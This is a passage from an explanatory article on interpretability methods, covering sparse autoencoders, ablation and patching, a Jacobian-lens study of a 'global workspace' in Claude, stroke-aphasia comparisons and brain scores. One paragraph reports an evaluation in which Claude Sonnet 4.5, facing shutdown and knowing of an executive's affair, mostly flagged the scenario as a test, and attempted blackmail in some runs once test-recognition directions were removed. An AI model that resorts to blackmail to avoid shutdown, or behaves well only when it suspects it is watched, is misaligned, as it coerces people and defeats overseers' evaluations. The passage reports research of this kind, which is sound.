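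The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one may be the important one. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer a question. These features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to ask why these features were inactive, but must already suspect that they matter in order to include them in the graph.

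Finally, the replacement model might compute the same output in a different way from the original model. Its exact match on a prompt is no evidence against this, since the corrections guarantee the match. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. Predicted and measured influences between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are thus a good source of hypotheses, and they are more reliable for short links than for long chains.

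### Work since the first graphs

Other groups have since reduced the computing power the method needs and applied it more widely. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a public software library for training cross-layer transcoders. Training one with 65,536 features per layer for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight high-end processors. The features reproduced about 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity they were meant to imitate. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text, although people still derive the final circuit from each graph by hand.

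Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. They report that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next words. If this holds generally, a short explanation may be enough to account for a model's most likely next word even when the full computation is much larger.

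In July 2026, Anthropic's team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the summary in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's automated feed of the team's posts, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain. Evidence for a similar division in a language model would not by itself show that the model is conscious.

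A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether activating it changes the model's behaviour. A name based only on the texts that activate a feature gives little information about those connections.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain mostly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. If the features were the true parts of the network's activity, the dictionaries should have agreed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way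 of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to see which features reappeared. They counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions rarely come that close, because in hundreds of dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries, though most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in nearly none. This is a better result than Paulo and Belrose's, but it comes from a much smaller model and from dictionaries an eighth of the size.

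The features that did not come back mattered less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones, to allow for how rarely they are active, and the predictions still suffered much less. Many of these features responded to surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, though, they covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. Like two surveyors measuring one field along different pairs of lines, the dictionaries described the same region with different features, so these individual features are not facts about the network itself.

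A plausible description is not enough to show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic system still found plausible descriptions for the features.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains, and no size is obviously right. A small dictionary might have one feature for the word "bank", and a larger one might split it into a feature for investment banks and another for river banks. Barez and colleagues point out that splitting can be helpful, as it is here, but can also produce many narrow features that each respond to a particular word.

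Absorption is more troublesome, because the affected feature looks reliable but isn't. A feature for words that start with S may be active on almost all such words but inactive on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents the initial S. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for everything else about the word. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature that points midway between the two directions reconstructs the activations equally well with a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

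Anyone who used the S feature as a detector would miss "short". Missing that word is harmless, but a feature for deception could have similar exceptions. Researchers can look for them by training a probe on the same property and checking where the probe responds but the feature does not. This requires them to already know which property they care about.

According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder's dictionary are never or almost never active.

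### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Dictionaries improve on reading units one at a time, but not always on simpler ways of grouping the units' activity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared an early sparse autoencoder with k-means, a decades-old method that sorts data points into groups and takes the centre of each group. In an image network, the autoencoder found directions that were easier to interpret than single units, and k-means found directions that were easier still. In language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders were clearly better than single units whose weak activations they had set to zero.

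In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and ordinary linear probes had done better. Barez and colleagues call the approach behind such decisions *pragmatic interpretability*. Its supporters choose tasks that stand in for real safety problems and use whatever method performs best on them. *Ambitious interpretability*, by contrast, aims for a complete account of how a network works.

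Lindsey and colleagues give the best reason for not relying on probes alone. A probe can only test a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of, and they expect thinking of hypotheses to become harder as models become more capable. They had expected the model to improvise its rhyme, so they might never have trained a probe to look for a planned word at the line break. They report that once a graph exists, a trained person can often spot its main mechanisms within ten minutes. They think it quite likely that they will replace their transcoders with something significantly different.

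Other researchers who want fuller explanations train networks in which each unit has few connections or few units are active at once, so that there is less to disentangle afterwards. Barez and colleagues also describe work by Miller and colleagues, who train a language model further together with its dictionary while keeping the dictionary's directions perpendicular, so that each set of activations has only one description in terms of the features. Findings from these networks may not apply to the models people use. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* warned in 2023 that leading models are difficult to train under such constraints, and that the constraints do not always make a model easier to interpret.

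The disagreement arises partly because people want to use these methods for different purposes. A company that wants to catch requests for malware knows what it is looking for, can collect examples, and should probably train a probe. A probe doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model has learned a goal that nobody thought to test for. A method that works on a quarter of prompts is still of some use there, as long as nobody takes a failure to find such a goal as evidence that the model doesn't have one.

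### Sparse models of brain recordings

Neuroscientists have started to use the newer versions of sparse coding on their own recordings. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method called DUNL, developed at Harvard, which splits the activity of a single neuron into a few overlapping responses. It models the neuron's firing rate at time $t$ as

$$r(t) \approx \sum_k \sum_j x_{kj}\, h_k(t - t_{kj})$$

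where $h_k$ is the shape of one kind of response, $t_{kj}$ is a time at which it occurs and $x_{kj}$ is its strength on that occasion. Only a few responses occur in any stretch of the recording, so the description is sparse.

Neurons that release dopamine respond both to how much an event stands out (its *salience*) and to how good it is (its *value*). In an invented example, the salience response is 4, 1 and 0 spikes in three successive moments, and the value response is 0, 2 and 3. A loud bang has salience but no value, so it gives 4, 1, 0. A drop of juice gives both responses, for a total of 4, 3, 3. A drop worth twice as much gives 4, 5, 6. A neuroscientist who averaged the three trials would get 4, 3, 3 and see only one response. By comparing single trials, DUNL can find both responses and the strength of each. Ba reports that it separated salience from value in real dopamine neurons,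 and that it also worked on neural recordings involving whisker movements and smells.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) put a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice, to find out what the transformer had learned about the visual cortex. This method is indirect because the autoencoder finds features of the transformer, and researchers still have to show that those features also describe the mice's visual cortex.

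This is harder with recordings from brains, because an electrode array picks up only some of the neurons in a region. Two features can overlap completely in the recorded neurons even if they are distinct in the whole population. In the example with three features in two dimensions, if the researcher could record only the first unit, the three features would give it values of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and no method could tell the second feature from the third.

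Noise makes it difficult to choose the penalty. If a neuron's spikes arrive at random with an average of four per trial, the count typically varies by about two from trial to trial, even when the stimulus is the same. A small penalty will produce false features that fit this variation, while a large one will remove weak features that are real. DUNL models the random variation in spike counts, which reduces the problem but can't recover information lost to noise.

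Experiments on animals are short, which makes rare features especially hard to study. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average. At that rate, a feature would occur about 540,000 times in the 300 million tokens that *CLT-Forge* used for training, but only about twice in an experiment with 1,000 trials.

Ba asks whether the components that DUNL and sparse autoencoders find are the true ones, since people still have to label them. He suggests studying brains and networks as they solve puzzles and play games, whose rules limit how they can be solved. Researchers could then compare the components with a short list of algorithms.

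## Lesions and other interventions

Neuroscientists have long been able to learn whether a part of the brain matters by studying people who have lost it. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient with damage near the front of the left side of his brain who could hardly speak but understood much of what people told him. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. Researchers now damage language models to learn which parts matter. They can do this far more precisely than a stroke does, but the results are not much easier to interpret.

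### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

If damage to a region takes away an ability, the region was *necessary* for it. If activating the region is enough to produce the behaviour, its activity was *sufficient*, at least while the rest of the brain was working. When either of two regions can do a job, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A region can also be necessary for a very general reason, like the many transistors on the 6502 that were necessary for all three games.

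Suppose a patient with damage to region A repeats 95 per cent of words correctly but understands only 50 per cent of sentences. Region A may be involved in understanding sentences. Or understanding sentences may be harder than repeating words, so that damage almost anywhere would affect it first. Now suppose a second patient, with damage to region B, understands 95 per cent of sentences but repeats only 50 per cent of words correctly. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. It is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different regions, but it doesn't show what either region computes.

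Most ways of interfering with a brain have a rough counterpart in a network:

| In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|
| A stroke or surgical lesion | *Ablation*: switching off units, weights or a direction |
| Silencing neurons briefly with light | Ablation at chosen tokens only |
| Stimulating neurons with a current or with light | *Steering*: adding a direction to the activations |
| No close counterpart | *Activation patching*: replacing activations with those from another input |

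Stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so it often affects neighbouring regions together. Ablation is more precise, but the researcher has to choose what to replace a unit's activation with. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 5 and 7, with an average of 6. Setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to 6 still removes the information carried by its variation, but disrupts the rest of the model less.

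Researchers can also remove a direction instead of a unit. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this to features that are active mainly in one language, using the formula

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^{\mathsf T} x$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $\hat d$ is the feature's direction, with length 1. If the activations are (4, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activations contain 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 4, of that direction. Subtracting 4 times the direction leaves (1.6, −1.2), which contains none of it. Steering is the reverse. Adding twice the direction to the original activations gives (5.2, 3.6).

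### Swapping a spider for an ant

A patching experiment can test a more specific claim than an ablation can. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. They first needed a direction for each word. For every layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the activations in the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

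$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and the average runs over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later positions in each. From this they derived the direction for each token in the vocabulary that on average makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. Averaging removes directions that lead to the token in only one text. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*.

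One experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 went as follows.

1. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Its most likely next token was "8". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
2. They measured how much of the spider direction and how much of the ant direction the activations contained. With invented amounts of 5 and 1, the activations would be $5v_{\text{spider}} + 1v_{\text{ant}} + r$, where $r$ is everything else.
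3. They exchanged the two amounts, giving $1v_{\text{spider}} + 5v_{\text{ant}} + r$, and did this at every token.
4. They let the remaining layers run as usual. The most likely next token was now "6".

Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, which general damage would be unlikely to do. If the researchers had only removed the spider direction, general damage could have explained any failure. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

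The swap might instead change the answer directly, because the spider direction contains a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for "8" and "6". If the animal swap worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network.

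### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by scanning her while she reads sentences and while she reads strings of made-up words, then finding the areas that respond more to the sentences. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues used this kind of test, called a *localiser*, on language models. They selected the units that responded most to language, set them to zero, and found that this impaired the models' language far more than zeroing random units did. They concluded that the selected units form a language network.

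*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero is destructive and that the localiser may have picked out outliers, units with unusually extreme activations. Zeroing these could disrupt whatever the model was doing, including its language. Random units are a weak control because a random sample would contain few outliers. Ablating other units with equally extreme activations would be a fairer comparison.

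*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes a similar experiment on seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena, each tested with pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each phenomenon, the researchers ablated the 1 per cent of units that responded to it most. This lowered accuracy by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. The average depends heavily on two models, which lost 20.91 and 12.72 per cent, while the other five lost 3.9 per cent on average and one of them only 0.76. Ablation did not lower accuracy more for phenomena whose units were more consistent from one set of sentences to another, which is further evidence that how reliably a unit responds is a poor guide to its importance.

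A comparison with random units is only half of a double dissociation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models. The researchers estimated each unit's importance for each language by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then ablated the most selective units. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but ablating the English units hurt English significantly more than Chinese in just five, so only those five showed a double dissociation.

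A common statistical test would have hidden this. Suppose that ablating the Chinese units raises the prediction penalty by 0.5 for Chinese and 0.1 for English, while ablating the English units raises it by 0.2 for both. The extra harm to the targeted language is 0.4 for the Chinese units and zero for the English units. The sum is positive, which suggests that both sets of units are specialised, although only the Chinese units are. In the study, this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. Which language appeared separable also depended on how the researchers measured importance.

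One possible reason for the asymmetry is that models use some of their English machinery for other languages. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found a shared core of weights important for English, Chinese and French. Zeroing these weights increased *perplexity*, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, by several orders of magnitude. Zeroing the weights specific to one language did more selective harm. Zeroing the core shows that it is necessary, but gives few clues to what it does, because the model can then barely predict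 text.

### Giving damaged models a test for stroke patients

People with *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, make characteristic errors. Asked to name a picture of a sheep, one person might say "goat", another might say "sheeb", and a third might say nothing. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared these errors with those of a damaged language model. They used a database of 410 people with lasting aphasia after a stroke. Many records lacked transcribed errors or adequate brain scans, which left 214 people for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.

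They used these patients' data to derive formulas that predict the damage to each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of different errors. The best formula explained 26 per cent of the variation in damage to its region, so even in people, errors indicate only roughly where the damage is.

They then damaged LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 13 billion parameters that can also look at pictures. They changed a selection of the weights in one layer at a time according to

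$$w' = w(1 + \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with an average of zero. With $\varepsilon = -0.4$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3. By varying the layer, the share of units affected and the typical size of $\varepsilon$, they produced 7,200 damaged versions. They gave these the patients' tests and dropped the versions that made almost no errors, hardly ever answered or made almost only one kind of error.

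They put each remaining version's error profile into the formulas to predict a brain lesion. They then checked whether the real lesions of the five patients with the most similar errors resembled the prediction more than the lesions of five random patients did. The matched patients' lesions were closer to the prediction for 67.1 per cent of the 1,987 versions tested on naming and 68.3 per cent of the 2,228 tested on sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance. The average improvement was small, with the correlation with the predicted lesion rising by 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

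This is much weaker evidence of a similarity between model and brain than it seems, because the model contributes only its error profile to the comparison. Given an invented profile with 40 per cent errors of meaning and 10 per cent errors of sound, the formulas would predict the damage typical of patients who make such errors. The five patients with the most similar errors would tend to have that damage, because the researchers fitted the formulas to those same patients. To find out whether the model matters, they would need to replace its error profiles with invented ones, but their control replaced the patients instead. The thousands of versions are also not independent tests, because they all come from one model and the researchers compared them with the same patients.

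Versions that made many errors of meaning led to predictions of damage in the brain's lower language pathway, and versions that made many errors of sound led to predictions of damage in the upper one, which matches the pattern in people. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this result, too, may come from the human data. They claim only that the behaviour matches, not that the mechanisms do. Two of them own stakes in companies that hold patents related to the method.

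The findings about the model itself don't depend on the formulas. Errors of meaning were most common after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20 of its 40, and the first five layers tolerated damage well. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, probably because the model assembles its answers from tokens rather than sounds. Some of the model's errors looked the same as patients' errors but probably had different causes. For example, a patient who says nothing may be unable to find the word, while a badly damaged model may have stopped producing usable text.

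Fridriksson and colleagues propose a better test, which starts with the patients and finds the model damage that best reproduces each one's errors. If patients who confuse meanings consistently matched different layers from patients who confuse sounds, this would be evidence about how the model is organised. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses the clinical categories of aphasia only to describe how models fail, and avoids brain anatomy. It reports that these failures correspond both to specialised circuits and to directions in the activations, and explores whether subtracting a direction can reverse a simulated lesion.

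### How the undamaged parts respond

Damage to one part of a system changes the signals that the rest receives and may change how the rest works. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a region involved in song disrupts the bird's singing at once. Destroying the region also disrupts singing at first, but the singing then recovers. The recovery shows that the bird can eventually sing without the region, even though the silencing alone makes it seem essential.

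This happens because suddenly silencing a region also disturbs the regions that normally receive its signals. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 8. It receives a song signal that varies between 2 and 4, plus a steady 5 from the region under study, so it fires at the peaks of the song signal. If a researcher silences the region, the input never exceeds 4 and the neuron stops firing. If the neuron's threshold later falls to 3, it fires at the right moments again. In this invented example, the region supplied background activity the neuron needed to fire, but no information about the song.

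Sudden silencing can therefore make a region look more important than it is, while recovery after a lesion can have the opposite effect because another region may have taken over the lost function.

Language models can compensate too. Each layer has many *attention heads*, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that when they ablated heads, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer. If removing it makes later parts add 2 more than usual, the score falls by only 1, which understates the head's normal effect. Unlike the finch, the model doesn't need time to recover, because its weights stay the same and the later parts are only responding to different inputs.

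In a network, researchers can prevent this by holding the later parts at the activations they had in the undamaged run. The score then falls by the full 3. Nobody can do this to a whole brain, but neuroscientists can learn about compensation by silencing regions together. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on each side of the brain predicted the coming movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the previous pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. So each side could restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

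### Testing for a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues used swaps like the one with the spider to test whether Claude has something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small workspace that they all share. A person can then talk about the information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version of the theory in terms of neurons.

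The theory concerns what information can be used for, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They reasoned that a workspace should contain whatever the model can talk about, which is what the Jacobian lens finds. Around 25 of the lens's directions are noticeably active at any one time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. The researchers call this part of the activity the *J-space*.

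The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that changing them alters its output. Their effect on unspoken reasoning is better evidence. For 90 prompts that required an unspoken step, the researchers built a representation of that step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the rest, which contained most of the variation, did so in 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space at its normal values, so most of the effect of swapping the rest had also passed through the J-space.

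They also tested whether different processes read the same contents. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 types of question, about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swaps worked poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

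In the theory, routine processing doesn't need the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar test with the length of lines of text, changing a count in the forties to one in the sixties changed the model's answer about the length from 46 to 65, but didn't affect where it broke its own lines.

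This is one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an intervention that stopped the model from writing Spanish but left it able to name the language. Even without it, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the result, because the swap produced specific wrong answers rather than general failure.

Difficulty is more of a concern in another experiment, in which the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced two-step reasoning almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive or negative. It also greatly harmed sonnet writing, but sonnets may just be easier to spoil than multiple-choice answers. A comparison using the same mathematics problems is more convincing. Ablation did much less harm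 when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, as one would expect if the model can use written working in place of the workspace.

Researchers can also use the method to find out how much a model's good behaviour in a test depends on recognising the test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3 per cent and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

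Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the study a landmark but raise several objections. In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a sudden, all-or-nothing burst of activity called *ignition*. They thought the study's first draft hadn't shown this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other.

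Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active directions were a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. But many of these directions represent aspects of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Applied to the brain, the theory predicts that the workspace has specialised neurons with long fibres, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops, while a transformer passes activity through its layers in one direction and can loop only by reading the text it has already written. Claude has no body, and it keeps no lasting memory of events because a conversation does not change its weights.

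These reviewers helped develop the theory and discussed the experiments with the researchers before publication. They wrote at Anthropic's invitation for its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Outsiders can try the lens only on open models, as *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does with a small example.

The lens is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might misbehave in a well-practised way without using the J-space.

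Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of whether Claude has experiences to disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed. But they acknowledge that someone who is certain that Claude feels nothing could conclude that Claude's workspace refutes their theory.

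## Measuring how closely networks resemble brains

Dehaene and Naccache compared Claude with the brain by checking it against a theory of consciousness. Other researchers try to measure how closely a network resembles a brain by testing how well the network's activations predict brain recordings. They call the result a *brain score*. If a network worked like a brain area, an explanation of the network might also explain the brain area, and findings about brains might suggest what to look for in networks.

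### How to compute a brain score

Suppose a monkey and a network process the same photographs while researchers record one neuron and two units. The researchers use most of the photographs to find the weighted sum of the two activations that comes closest to the neuron's spike counts. In this invented example the best fit is $2a_1 + a_2$. They then apply the formula, unchanged, to four photographs they had held back:

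| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bear | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Chair | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The correlation between predicted and recorded spikes is 0.6. Even a perfect model would not reach 1, because the neuron responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same photograph. If the neuron's responses to two showings correlate at 0.64, a model that predicted its average response exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64}$, or 0.8, with a single showing. This limit is the *noise ceiling*, and the brain score is

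$$\frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75$$

Some researchers report the share of variance instead, which means squaring both numbers. The same result then becomes 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56.

Real networks have thousands of units per layer, but many experiments have only a few hundred stimuli. With so many activations, a formula can fit any set of training recordings perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights, a method called *ridge regression*, and always test the formula on recordings not used to fit it.

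### Vision networks and the ventral stream

The *ventral stream* is the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, near the end of this stream. Nobody had designed the networks' units to imitate those neurons. Researchers later set up Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour from several experiments.

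A network that predicts the ventral stream well can help settle questions about the brain. Stanford HAI's *How Artificial Neural Networks Help Us Understand Neural Networks* describes a long dispute over whether the medial temporal lobe contributes to perception as well as memory. Experimenters had relied on intuition to decide which tasks needed only perception, so they interpreted their data differently. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues used a network in place of the ventral stream to estimate how well someone could do each task without the medial temporal lobe. They concluded that the apparently conflicting data fitted a single account.

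### High scores for the wrong reasons

Jeffrey Bowers, who also criticised Centaur, thinks brain scores have misled researchers about vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object that a brain score averages over images that differ in shape, colour, texture and much else, so it doesn't show which of these properties produced the good predictions.

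Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each photograph in a training set. The patch's position indicated the category, and the network learned to classify by the patch instead of the object. In one version, they put patches close together for categories that evoked similar neural responses in a monkey. The network trained on this version matched the monkey's neurons about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, as measured by representational similarity analysis. Unpublished results suggested that scores from linear fits also rise sharply when the test images contain such patches.

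The experiment needed a deliberate arrangement of patches, so it is evidence only that a network can score well without recognising objects as a monkey does. But ordinary photographs contain similar correlations. An elephant's shape nearly always appears with an elephant's skin, so a network that responds to skin could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

To separate shape from texture, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. People call such a picture a cat. One network classified it as an elephant with 64 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. CORnet-S, which its developers had called the best current model of the ventral stream, also relies mostly on texture.

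Bowers and colleagues list many other experiments in which networks and people differ. In one, networks could still recognise silhouettes after researchers rearranged the parts, but did much worse when the outlines were jagged. People show the opposite pattern, because they rely on overall shape. In another experiment, people judge whether the upper of two vertical lines is to the left or right of the lower one. A square drawn around the lines makes this harder, but adding more squares makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Standard networks don't show this improvement, but an older model built to group shapes in this way reproduces some of it.

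People and networks may also make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate. To measure this, researchers compare how often they are right or wrong on the same images with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a person and a network are each right 80 per cent of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent of images. For images reduced to their edges, the ten networks then at the top of Brain-Score had a $\kappa$ of 0.17. At 80 per cent accuracy, a network with this $\kappa$ would agree with a person on about 73 per cent of images instead of 68.

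The rankings rested on little data. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, the scores for the inferotemporal cortex came from five studies of three monkeys in total. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* discusses a case in which the most predictive networks did not match key properties of the brain circuit they were meant to model.

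### Replies to the critics of vision models

The Brain-Score researchers reject this approach to judging models. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complain that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives, avoid public benchmarks and favour a separate model for each phenomenon. Instead, they propose adding more comparisons with people to their benchmarks. This would answer part of the criticism, as long as the benchmarks score each experimental condition separately. Brain-Score already included experiments that varied texture and shape, but it averaged the results across conditions.

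The two sides also disagree about what a model has to do. DiCarlo and colleagues require it to accept images as input. Many psychological models can't, although some explain experimental results that networks don't, such as the effect of the squares. Models that can't process images are incomplete, but so is a network that can process any photograph and gets the elephant-skinned cat wrong.

In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) found that as networks became larger and more accurate, their strategies became less like those of people. They think different training data and learning algorithms would fix this. Bowers and colleagues, however, report that networks trained on much larger datasets made errors somewhat more like people's. Both findings can be true, because two systems may make similar errors while using different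 parts of an image.

In their response to the commentaries, Bowers et al. agreed that networks will play an important role in modelling human vision, but continued to object to exaggerated claims. The dispute has since shifted to what counts as a test. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (2026) reports their argument that many celebrated demonstrations of similarity fail even a minimal standard, because the researchers did nothing that would have revealed a difference if one existed. The test using the picture of the elephant-skinned cat meets this standard, because a network that relied on texture was likely to fail it.

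### Language models and drifting brain signals

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL did best, and on one set it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Even models with random weights did well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design makes it brain-like before any training.

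Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found simpler explanations for much of this. They focused on brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both sets.

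This matters because scans taken close together in time tend to be alike. Suppose a voxel's readings for the four sentences of one passage are 5.0, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.3, while its readings for another passage are all close to 3. If the 5.1 is in the test set, the average of the other three readings from its passage, 5.17, predicts it closely. That prediction uses no information about the sentence except which passage it belongs to.

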